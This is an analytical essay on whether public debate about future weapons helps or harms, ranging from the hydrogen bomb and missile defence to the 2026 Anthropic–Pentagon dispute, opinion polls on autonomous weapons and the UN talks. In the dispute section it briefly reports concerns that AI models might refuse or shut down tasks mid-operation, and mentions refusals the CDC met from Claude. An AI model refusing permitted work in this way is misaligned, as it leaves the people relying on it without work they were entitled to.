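The United States decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb with very little public debate. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the physicist Edward Teller and others pressed for a crash programme to build a bomb powered by nuclear fusion. Such a bomb could be about a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody yet had a working design.

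The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, for advice. At the end of October the committee reported that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. All eight members at the meeting nevertheless opposed such an effort. Six of them wrote that the United States should never build the bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite all nations to pledge not to develop it, and thought that existing instruments would probably detect preparations for a test by a country that broke the pledge. The committee also recommended declassifying enough information for the government to state its policy in public.

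President Truman kept the discussion of the hydrogen bomb secret. A senator mentioned the bomb on television in November 1949 and newspapers took up the story, but the people who knew the facts could not discuss them publicly. On 31 January 1950 Truman met three senior advisers for about seven minutes, asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and announced that day that work on it would continue. Two months later the Atomic Energy Commission had 3,000 copies of *Scientific American* burned because of an article on the bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe.

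The committee's report contains several good arguments, but secrecy kept them from anyone who could have pressed the president to answer them. The United States never proposed Fermi and Rabi's pledge to the Soviet Union, so nobody learned how Stalin would have replied. Herbert York, who had directed a nuclear weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the pledge would have been a fairly safe gamble, because the United States had many more atomic bombs and could have caught up after a Soviet hydrogen bomb test.

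A public debate might not have stopped the hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists were already working on one, and Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness. Americans frightened by the Soviet atomic test might also have demanded the hydrogen bomb more loudly than Truman's advisers did.

The case also shows how quickly technical arguments can stop applying. The committee doubted the design it was shown, and that design did fail. But in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one that worked, and the United States tested it the next year. Oppenheimer later called the new design "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue about it. The moral objection had not changed, but it was harder to accept without the practical one.

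### Missile defence

The American argument over missile defence was far more open. In 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a limited system of nuclear-armed interceptors to protect cities from a Chinese attack. Bethe and another physicist, Richard Garwin, explained its weaknesses in *Scientific American* in March 1968, and this time the government did not censor the article. Above the atmosphere, a light balloon travels on the same path as a heavy warhead, so an attacker could hide a few warheads among many decoys. The defender's own nuclear explosions could also blind its radars. If adding warheads and decoys cost less than adding interceptors, the attacker could always overwhelm the defence.

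People in the suburbs of Boston, Chicago and Seattle objected to having nuclear missiles near their homes. In March 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which would mainly defend missile bases in thinly populated states. Scientists testified on both sides in the Senate that spring and summer. On 6 August an amendment to stop Safeguard failed on a 50 to 50 tie, and the vice president also voted against it. Formal arms talks with the Soviet Union began in November. The treaty the two countries signed in May 1972 allowed each country two defended sites, with 100 interceptors at each site.

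The debate clearly brought out facts, and citizens' objections helped to move the planned sites. It is much harder to show that the debate produced the treaty. President Johnson had proposed talks on missile defence to the Soviet government in January 1967, two years before the Senate hearings. Nixon also narrowly won the vote, and his officials argued that the Soviet Union bargained because it feared a system Congress had agreed to fund. Supporters of the debate can answer that such a close vote made a large American system look politically impossible, so Nixon gave up little by signing. Both accounts may be partly true. Emanuel Adler, a scholar of international relations, added a slower cause in a 1992 article, which traced how American specialists developed the case against missile defence and put it to Soviet scientists at private meetings in the 1960s.

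In an agreed statement, the negotiators also covered defences that did not yet exist. If either side created defences "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, the two would discuss limits on them. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to develop defences in space, claimed that the treaty allowed it to develop and test such systems. Senators and several of the original negotiators disagreed. Opponents of the new systems could cite the statement, but it did not settle the question. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

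The two decisions differed in too many ways for us to conclude from them that secrecy leads to weapons and openness to treaties. In 1949 the United States had just lost its nuclear monopoly, and a hydrogen bomb was expected to deliver a great deal of destructive power for the money. By 1969 the two sides were close to parity and satellites could check compliance with a treaty, while missile defence was expensive and might not work. Any of these differences could explain the outcomes, even if the debate had no effect.

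### Whether "if" has turned into "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the best-known case against this kind of debate in *If and Then* (2007), an article about the ethics of nanotechnology. He objected to arguments that begin with a mere possibility and end with a demand on the present. For example, someone says that if medicine ever conquers ageing, withholding the treatment might amount to murder. Soon people drop the "if" and accuse anyone who doubts that medicine can do this of helping to kill people. Nordmann also thought that ethical concern is scarce, and that people should not waste it on incredible futures while real developments need attention.

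Both sides of the debate on military AI sometimes blame their opponents for harms that are still hypothetical. A campaigner may worry that cheap robots could massacre civilians and end up treating a government that refuses a ban as an accomplice. A defender of autonomous weapons may argue that machines could make fewer errors than soldiers, then hold the campaigner responsible for deaths that the machines might have prevented. Both accusations still need evidence that the machines will behave as predicted.

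Rebecca Roache replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that whether an issue is speculative is the wrong test. People should direct their concern where it will do the most good, which is not always at what is happening now or is most likely to happen. A ban on speculation would also leave science without moral guidance until its results had arrived. Her argument seems right for an AI with authority to launch nuclear weapons, since the danger is enormous and states can still easily avoid it. But applying her standard requires estimating how much good the concern will do, which is very hard for a vague danger such as an AI commander far beyond human ability.

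Armin Grunwald accepted more of the criticism, granting in *From Speculative Nanoethics to Explorative Philosophy of Nanotechnology* (2010) that speculative ethics can't tell anyone what to do now. But he thought exploring a possible future was still useful for clarifying concepts and testing how plausible a vision is, which matters because visions already influence what governments fund. By this standard, Roff's database was a good use of early debate, since it would help people understand autonomy whether or not the feared weapons ever arrived.

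Nordmann's criticism is therefore strongest against calls for immediate, burdensome action. It is much weaker against a trigger rule, which requires action only if the capability appears.

### Distraction from present harms

Other critics say that talk of future machines distracts people from what armies are already doing. If concern is as scarce as Nordmann believed, worry about one danger should reduce worry about another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this for AI in general in three experiments, published in 2025. They showed headlines about AI to a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

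That is good evidence about readers of headlines, but diplomats' time is more limited. The CCW meets for only a few weeks a year, so discussing one weapon leaves less time for others. But the blinding laser talks in 1995 took only four half-days from a conference on landmines, and most states accepted a ban on anti-personnel mines two years later. The stronger complaint is about which military uses of AI get attention. Just Security notes that much of the public debate on military AI has focused on autonomous weapons, which may well have left less time for software that proposes targets to people.

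### Races that start with a warning

There is some evidence that debate about a decisive weapon may persuade rivals to build it. In the late 1950s American politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap", claiming that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. The warnings added to the pressure for a large American missile force. In September 1961 American intelligence put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers, but the United States went on to build a thousand Minuteman missiles. A 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, a leader of al-Qaeda, is a more direct example. He wrote that his group had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

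But secrecy can also start a race. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a private letter that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped to start the American project, although the German one never got very far. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to start a programme.

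Whether debate encourages an arms race probably depends on what people say. Saying "whoever gets this first will win" gives others a reason to build the weapon, while saying "this could fire on its owner's troops" does not. Zawahiri's memo is a reason to be most careful when discussing cheap weapons that small groups could make, and to leave out details of how to make them. Large states already follow one another's research on autonomous drones, so public debate about those drones reveals much less.

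### Alarm and useful research

There is less evidence that alarm discourages useful research. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined the DNA of different species, because nobody knew whether the results might be dangerous. They met in California the next year and agreed on safety rules. By 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria, so the public alarm and short pause did not cripple the field.

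Binding rules can do more damage than debate. Dias and colleagues reported in 2010 that after the United States tightened its laws on dangerous microbes, the number of papers published on them per dollar of funding fell by a factor of two to five. This finding supports caution about regulation but gives little reason for caution about debate.

According to Popular Science, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of AI, thought that talk of an AI apocalypse harmed the field. Both still signed the 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, presumably because they distinguished a warning about one use of AI from a warning about AI in general.

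In 2018, protests by Google employees led the company not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. The protests did discourage military work, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and Google later returned to defence work.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense fell out over a use of AI that neither said was happening. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

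Anthropic gave different reasons for its positions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He did not raise that objection to fully autonomous weapons, writing that they "may prove critical for our national defense" and that partly autonomous weapons were already vital in Ukraine. But he said the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that proper guardrails did not yet exist. He said the department had not accepted his offer to work with it on reliability.

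So Anthropic's refusal of the use was temporary, like a moratorium that ends when a technology matures. It had the same weakness as the Senate draft's "temporary" rules, because Amodei named no test of reliability. It was also only a term in a contract, and the district court found that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limit.

Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other frontier model, in autonomous weapons. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied wanting to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", as ClickOrlando (2026) reported. His denial doesn't rule out weapons that pick their own targets. Under Directive 3000.09, a commander can exercise human judgment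 by deciding where and when to send such a weapon. That decision involves a human, so the Pentagon could build the weapon without contradicting Parnell. Still, Parnell may be responding to a stigma when he says the department doesn't want weapons that it insists on the right to have.

SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as wanting a partner on autonomy "because someday it'll be real and we're starting to see earlier versions of that". He had presented Anthropic with hypothetical threats, including a drone swarm and a Chinese hypersonic missile. In the missile case, the United States had 90 seconds to respond, and a human operator might not be able to tell what to shoot at. By Michael's account, the company offered an exception each time, but he eventually decided that exceptions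 would not work because he could not predict every use over the next 20 years. Anthropic has disputed parts of his version.

Michael had a point about lists of exceptions, but if nobody can foresee how the Pentagon will use the model, there is also no way to promise that the model will be fit for those uses.

### Who should decide

Each side accused the other of claiming too much authority, although their stated positions were fairly close. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that it was free to choose another supplier. Parnell said the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*). Defense Secretary Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations, and said only the president and the American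 people would decide the future of the armed forces.

The remaining disagreement was about whether a supplier may limit how its product is used. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, put the government's side well for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that commanders face uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses. Michael said in a court declaration that, at one meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to cross a red line. If so, his alarm was reasonable, because nobody can run a missile defence that way. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

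Neither side's answer gave the public much of a say. A company's executives answer to its owners, and the phrase "all lawful uses" leaves the question to the law. But when Hegseth spoke of the American people deciding, Congress had passed no law on the Pentagon's use of AI models, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out. The Pentagon has its own directive, but it can rewrite it.

### The price of refusing and the debate that followed

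After President Trump's order of 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth had the company designated a supply chain risk under two laws. In August a district judge struck down one designation and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. In September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the danger that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation. The district court had found that Anthropic could not switch off a model it had delivered, but a model can also refuse a task because of its training. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into such refusals in 2025 while using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

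On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the request. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Early debate may burden society little, but this participant suffered heavy losses, and the courts disagree about whether its opinions or its contract terms were the reason. Other companies that sell to the Pentagon may be slower to raise doubts in public.

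The refusal affected politics more than the Pentagon's choice of models, since by Michael's account Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the demand to allow all lawful uses. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported on 11 March that Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, had called the administration's conduct "sophomoric" and that Senate Democrats had started drafting limits for the annual defence bill. Six days later Senator Slotkin introduced her bill, saying that "Congress is behind" (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026). The Senate committee's long section on autonomous weapons followed in June.

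The dispute was probably not the only cause. The Arms Control Association attributes the Senate's interest to growing unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon policy on AI, including Hegseth's order in January that suppliers accept any lawful use. In 2023, members of Congress had also proposed a ban on nuclear launches by AI. But the timing suggests that the dispute over one company's contract gave legislators a concrete question to debate and let the public see negotiations that would normally have stayed private.

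The dispute also provides some evidence that debate about future weapons need not distract from current military uses of AI. While the two sides argued about weapons that Claude did not yet power, the armed forces were using Claude in the war on Iran. In July, two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House bill that covers both kinds of use. The bill would require human oversight of lethal autonomous weapons and, for five years, make commanders check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI, as Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported.

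## Public opinion and the appeal to public conscience

Campaigners against autonomous weapons argue that public opinion has some force in law. They rely on the Martens clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague conference that banned dropping bombs from balloons. A modern version in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions states that, in cases no treaty covers, civilians and combatants are still protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

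### A rule or a guide

Human Rights Watch argues that the clause applies to autonomous weapons because no treaty specifically covers them. On a strong reading of the clause, humanity and public conscience are independent legal standards, so a weapon that offends either is arguably unlawful even if no other rule forbids it. Human Rights Watch quotes an American military tribunal at Nuremberg, which called these standards a "legal yardstick" for cases that specific rules don't cover. On a weaker reading, the clause only guides interpretation, so lawyers who are unsure what an existing rule requires should choose the meaning that fits public conscience. For example, if it is unclear whether a commander who launches a drone hours before it picks a target has taken all feasible precautions, public revulsion at unsupervised killing would favour a strict interpretation.

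Critics reply that the clause is a failsafe for gaps in the law, and that such gaps are rare. A weapon that complied with every treaty and custom would be very unlikely to violate the clause alone. Existing law has many rules on whom an army may attack, but it leaves a gap on whether a person must make the decision. Critics treat the lack of a rule as permission, but the clause exists partly so that the lack of a rule does not settle the matter.

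Courts have given the strong reading little support. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology", but it declined to call the weapons unlawful in every circumstance, although many people had been horrified by them for fifty years. No international court has outlawed a weapon on the basis of the clause alone. The clause has been more useful for persuading states to make new law. At the Red Cross meetings on blinding lasers, experts who disagreed about existing law largely agreed that the weapons would offend public conscience, and a treaty followed.

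The Russian Federation argued in its 2021 paper that humanity and public conscience cannot be the "absolute and sole sufficient condition" for restricting a weapon. Campaigners don't rely on these alone. They also cite civilian deaths and the lack of anyone to punish. Russia said it "therefore" opposed a binding treaty, but that doesn't follow, because a reason that is insufficient alone can still count alongside others. Its better point was that attitudes to a technology may change as people gain experience of it.

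### What the campaigners' polls found

The best-known polls come from the market research firm Ipsos, which ran two of them for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Ipsos told people that the UN was reviewing weapons that, unlike current drones, could select and attack targets without human intervention, and asked how they felt about using such weapons in war. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of ...* (2019) reports that in late 2018, 61 percent of 18,795 adults in 26 countries opposed their use, 22 percent supported it and 17 percent were unsure. Opposition had been 56 percent in a similar survey in January 2017. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports almost the same result as in 2018, from 20,505 adults in 28 countries.

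Opponents outnumbered supporters even in the countries whose governments resist a treaty. In 2018 opponents led by 59 to 18 percent in Russia and by 52 to 24 percent in the United States. The Russian sample was only 500 internet users, who were probably richer than most Russians. India was the main exception, where supporters made up 50 percent in 2018 and 56 percent two years later.

The overall figure is also a simple average of countries, so Hungary counts as much as India. Weighting by population would reduce opposition in 2018 from 61 to roughly 52 percent, which is a thin majority on which to base a claim about the conscience of humanity.

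Two-thirds of the opponents said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. Dean (2022) points out in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* that this is only about 40 percent of everyone asked. The remaining opposition is based on other worries, such as technical failure, which better engineering might remove.

Campaigners have sometimes presented polling evidence as stronger than it is. Human Rights Watch reports that 68 percent of Americans with a view opposed the weapons in a 2013 survey, but the figure was 55 percent among all respondents, including the undecided. In Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021), Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, said that public concerns "are telling political leaders to act now". But Ipsos, which ran the survey, had asked how people felt about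 using the weapons, not whether they wanted a treaty or when.

### How easily context changes the answer

The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested how firm this opposition was in an experiment published in 2016. When he gave no context, 48 percent of his American respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 38 percent supported them. Support rose when he told people that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives, or that other countries or armed groups were developing them.

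Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition put autonomous weapons in breach of the Martens clause. Most people know little about the subject, so their answers to polls may be what political scientists call non-attitudes, opinions formed only because someone asked. People who dislike all weapons may also tell pollsters that they oppose autonomous ones, even though autonomy is not the reason for their opposition.

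Charli Carpenter, the political scientist who ran the 2013 survey, objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that Horowitz's experiment included only scenarios that favoured the weapons, and none in which they malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians. Horowitz replied that he had tested what might change people's minds because they already opposed the weapons without prompting, and that he expected bad scenarios to increase opposition.

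Carpenter also distinguishes public opinion from public conscience. When the 2013 survey invited people to explain their answers in their own words, most supporters said they wanted to protect their own country's forces, whereas opponents tended to give moral reasons. If this distinction holds, Horowitz found that self-interest can outweigh conscience, but not that the public has no moral objections.

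This is a fair reply to the scenarios about American troops, but it doesn't cover every case. Someone who would accept an autonomous weapon if it killed fewer civilians than soldiers do is also making a moral judgement. Changing one's mind on hearing new facts doesn't show that the original opinion was empty, since people can sensibly oppose a new drug until they learn that it works. Horowitz's results are a good reason not to treat a single poll as humanity's verdict or support for the weapons as settled.

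A later experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, did include the risks. It varied what people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China were told about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and this information affected people similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, which suggests that some kinds of context matter much less than others.

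Defenders of autonomous weapons often blame the opposition on films. Kevin Young and Carpenter tested this in an experiment with 1,000 Americans, published in 2018, which they summarise on Good Authority. Calling the weapons "killer robots" had no significant effect on people's attitudes. Half the respondents answered questions about science fiction films before giving their views on the weapons and half afterwards, but the order made no significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed, and answering the film questions first strengthened the opposition of the most devoted fans.

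With about 500 people in each half, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points. It also can't show what Americans would think if nobody had ever made *The Terminator*, because a reminder just before a survey adds little to a lifetime of films. But it is good evidence against the idea that campaigners created the opposition with a frightening name.

### Once the weapons were in use

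By 2026, drones that find their own targets had reached the battlefield, and American forces were using AI to choose targets in Iran. But none of the pollsters asked the same people the same question before and after these developments.

In American surveys from 2018 and 2025, views on military AI depended partly on whether rivals were thought to be developing it. A 2018 Brookings survey found that 30 percent of adult internet users wanted AI developed for warfare and 39 percent did not. Support rose to 45 percent and opposition fell to 25 percent when respondents were asked to suppose that adversaries were already doing so. In 2025 Gallup found that 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) puts support at 39 percent and reports that opinions changed if another country was thought to be working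 on them. *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) confirmed the effect in an experiment with 2,500 Americans and found that news of allies developing the weapons also raised support.

In the fifth week of the war with Iran, a Fox News poll found nearly two-thirds of voters uncomfortable with the military using autonomous weapons. Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to be comfortable with it.

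| Survey of Americans | Subject of the question | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, 2013 | Robotic weapons that fire with no human in the loop | About 26% | 55% |
| Horowitz, 2016, no context given | Autonomous weapons | 38% | 48% |
| Brookings, 2018 | Developing AI for warfare | 30% | 39% |
| Ipsos, 2018 | Using autonomous weapons in war | 24% | 52% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 39% | 48% |
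| Fox News, 2026 | Comfort with the military using autonomous weapons | About 4 in 10 | Nearly two-thirds |

These figures show no clear trend, though differences in wording could easily hide a modest one. They do make it unlikely that opposition fell sharply once the weapons arrived.

Americans agree much more about human control. In the Fox News poll, 93 percent said that a human should have to make the final decision on a strike that could kill people. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), published two days before the war began, put the figure at 79 percent. The two questions differ, so the gap doesn't show that the war changed anyone's mind. The war also gave Americans little experience of weapons that select their own targets, because the AI in the news mostly proposed targets to people. The phrase "final decision" is also vague enough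 for nearly everyone to accept, since a commander who sends out a self-guiding drone could claim to have made it. Of the ITIF survey's 1,976 respondents, 49 percent supported researching AI-controlled weapons but not deploying them. That position is close to a moratorium on use and more lenient than the ban on development that Human Rights Watch wanted in 2016.

Outside the United States, the newest evidence is more favourable to the weapons than the Ipsos polls. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026, before the war with Iran. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was rated lowest in every country, but its average rating fell below the seven-point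 scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

This may not mean that people have become more accepting of the weapons. Ipsos asked about autonomous weapons in war, whereas Jungherr and colleagues described a defensive system attacking enemy units on a battlefield, which sounds much more like Phalanx than a drone hunting people through a town. They also did not survey people in Russia, Israel or Ukraine.

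They found that believing machines should never make life-and-death decisions predicted opposition to the autonomous defence system but hardly affected attitudes to the six uses as a whole. More surprisingly, believing that AI benefits society was a much stronger predictor of support, even for the autonomous system. People may therefore judge weapons they have never seen partly by their experience of everyday AI such as chatbots.

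### What an opinion about an unseen weapon is worth

People who have never seen an autonomous weapon can still judge whether only a human being should decide to kill. But they need evidence to judge whether the weapon would make more mistakes than a soldier, and few members of the public have any. Polls on whether people are for or against these weapons mix the two judgements together.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks people's moral reaction to killing by robots deserves weight even if nobody can justify it further. Societies differ on which treatment of a corpse counts as mutilation, but breaking the local convention is still disrespectful. Similarly, Sparrow thinks that if most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone shows contempt for that person's life, this is reason enough to seek a prohibition.

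Dean gives such feelings some weight, but not much. Suppose an enemy believes copper contaminates the soul and asks not to be shot with it. An army with equally good ammunition should respect the request, but not if copper bullets would end the war sooner and with much less suffering. If killer robots save enough lives, that should outweigh revulsion at them too. But nobody has yet shown that they would, so even on Dean's account the revulsion carries some weight now, though it supports a moratorium better than a permanent ban.

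Sparrow concedes that the revulsion may fade as the weapons become familiar, which is close to Russia's point about experience. Alarm about other technologies has faded in this way. In vitro fertilisation alarmed many people before the first birth in 1978 and is now routine. But experience can also harden opposition, as it did with poison gas after 1915.

If people drop their objections when rivals build the weapon, the majority that campaigners cite may disappear just as an arms race begins. Campaigners could argue for writing the rule now, while people can still judge the weapon without fear. Their opponents could answer that the rule would bind people to a view they held before they knew the danger of doing without the weapon. Polls can't settle this dispute, but a rule with a review date would let people reconsider.

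### Experiments on technologies that don't exist yet

Researchers can study opinion about a future weapon better by simulating it than by asking people to imagine it. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes assigning people at random to different versions of a simulated future technology and measuring what they do as well as what they say. The paper presents this as one way out of Collingridge's dilemma, because the experiments produce some evidence while the technology is still easy to change.

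The simulation can be a written description, a mock app, virtual reality or a staged encounter. In one study, hidden experimenters controlled a "robot boss" to see whether people would obey it. In their own work on self-driving cars, the three researchers found that people, as citizens, wanted the cars to save as many lives as possible but, as buyers, preferred cars that put passengers first. People may likewise oppose autonomous weapons for the world but want them for their own army.

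Rahwan and colleagues accept that such experiments can fail for three reasons. Participants may not behave as real users will. The technology may turn out differently, as nanotechnology did after researchers asked people about using it to enhance their minds. Society may change in the meantime, as when the Covid-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots. The researchers therefore recommend studying technologies that have at least reached a small prototype, and effects that are moderate and appear quickly. They also warn that exact numbers can give officials a false sense of precision.

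By these standards, the method suits some military questions very well. An experiment could measure how often officers reject a bad target proposed by software when they have ten seconds to decide, and whether a second screen of evidence helps. Researchers would learn more about human control from that than from another poll. But volunteers in a laboratory are not afraid of dying, and the method would be nearly useless for studying an AI commander far beyond human ability, which has no prototype and might change war altogether.

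### What people think after hearing both sides

Unlike poll respondents, members of a deliberative panel study the subject before they give their views. The organisers recruit people who resemble the wider population, give them evidence, and let them question experts from both sides.

South Korea used such a panel in 2017 to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In an initial survey, about 37 percent favoured finishing them, 28 percent were against and the rest were undecided. After a month of study and a three-day meeting, 59.5 percent of the 471 members chose to finish the reactors and 40.5 percent to abandon them. Both sides grew because most of the undecided had made up their minds. More than half the members also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in the long run. The government resumed construction.

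The initial survey would have predicted this result poorly, because over a third of the people surveyed had no view. The panel also judged two reactors separately from nuclear power in general. A panel on autonomous weapons might likewise accept missile defence but reject machines that hunt people. A single survey question about "autonomous weapons" would not capture that distinction.

A panel on weapons would have less evidence than the South Koreans, who could consult decades of records from working reactors. It would depend on forecasts and on whatever armies chose to disclose. Its organisers would also influence the outcome by choosing the experts. And a national panel would leave out the foreigners whom the weapons are most likely to kill, although the public conscience in the Martens clause presumably includes theirs.

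## What thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons show

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for far longer than any citizens' panel could, so their talks are a test of both sides' predictions. Sceptics expected experience to bring states closer to agreement, and roughly that happened in September 2026, when states agreed for the first time on a description of the weapons. Campaigners expected armies to grow attached to the weapons until control was no longer possible. Eleven weeks after the agreement, Russia and the United States stopped states from starting treaty negotiations, which is roughly what the campaigners had feared.

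### From a report to a draft text

Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* in November 2012, two days before the Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons. The Stop Killer Robots campaign began in April 2013. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties to the CCW agreed in 2013 to discuss the subject, held informal meetings of experts, and set up a formal group of governmental experts in 2016. The group's first session was postponed from August to November 2017 because several states had not paid their dues.

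| Date | Step in the debate | What was known to be in use |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Human Rights Watch calls for a ban | Automatic missile defences; Israel's Harpy, which attacks radars |
| May 2014 | First CCW meeting, an informal one | The same weapons; armed drones with remote pilots |
| July 2015 | AI researchers' open letter | Little change |
| December 2016 | CCW sets up its expert group | Azerbaijan had used Israel's Harop, which circles and then dives, usually on a target an operator has chosen |
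| November 2019 | CCW endorses 11 guiding principles | American AI that analyses drone video; Turkey's Kargu attack drone, advertised as able to act autonomously |
| December 2021 | Review conference fails to agree on negotiations | Drones in Libya that may have chosen their own targets; Israeli software that proposes targets in Gaza |
| December 2023 | First General Assembly resolution | A Ukrainian company says its drones have attacked without an operator |
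| December 2025 | Third General Assembly resolution | Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack after jamming cuts the link |

Nearly everyone overestimated how much time there was. Human Rights Watch had spoken of 20 or 30 years, and sceptics had said the weapons were still on the drawing board. The researchers who signed the 2015 letter came closest, forecasting "years, not decades". The mistake matters more for people who advised waiting than for people who advised haste, because waiting used up what little time there was.

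The guiding principles of 2019 affirmed that the law of war applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, but the principles are not binding. The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, passed its first resolution on the subject in 2023 by 152 votes to 4. Two years later 156 states backed a third resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). In it the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The United States, one of the few states whose support could decide whether a treaty worked, had voted for the first resolution but voted against this one.

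### The September report

The expert group's last task was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding (United Nations, 2025). The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024, and the group spent 30 days of formal meetings on the task over three years. In the December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), states recorded only provisional agreement, on the understanding that no part was final until they had agreed on the whole text.

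The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Earlier that day, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, in den Bosch explained that the report's description of an autonomous weapon covers any system that can select and engage targets without intervention, whatever its designers built it for. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function. The description allows an exception for weapons sent against a "specific group of targets", but in den Bosch said this means a group that the people planning the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. So a drone sent to find any tank in an area would count as an autonomous weapon, because the drone decides which tank to hit. The US Senate's draft is less clear about what its term "target class" means.

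*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) asks in its subtitle whether this is consensus without agreement, and the doubt is reasonable. The helpful explanation is in the chair's statement, which a government could later disown. Colombia said that future work should build on it. Turkey joined the consensus but stated for the record that the characterization is only descriptive, that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

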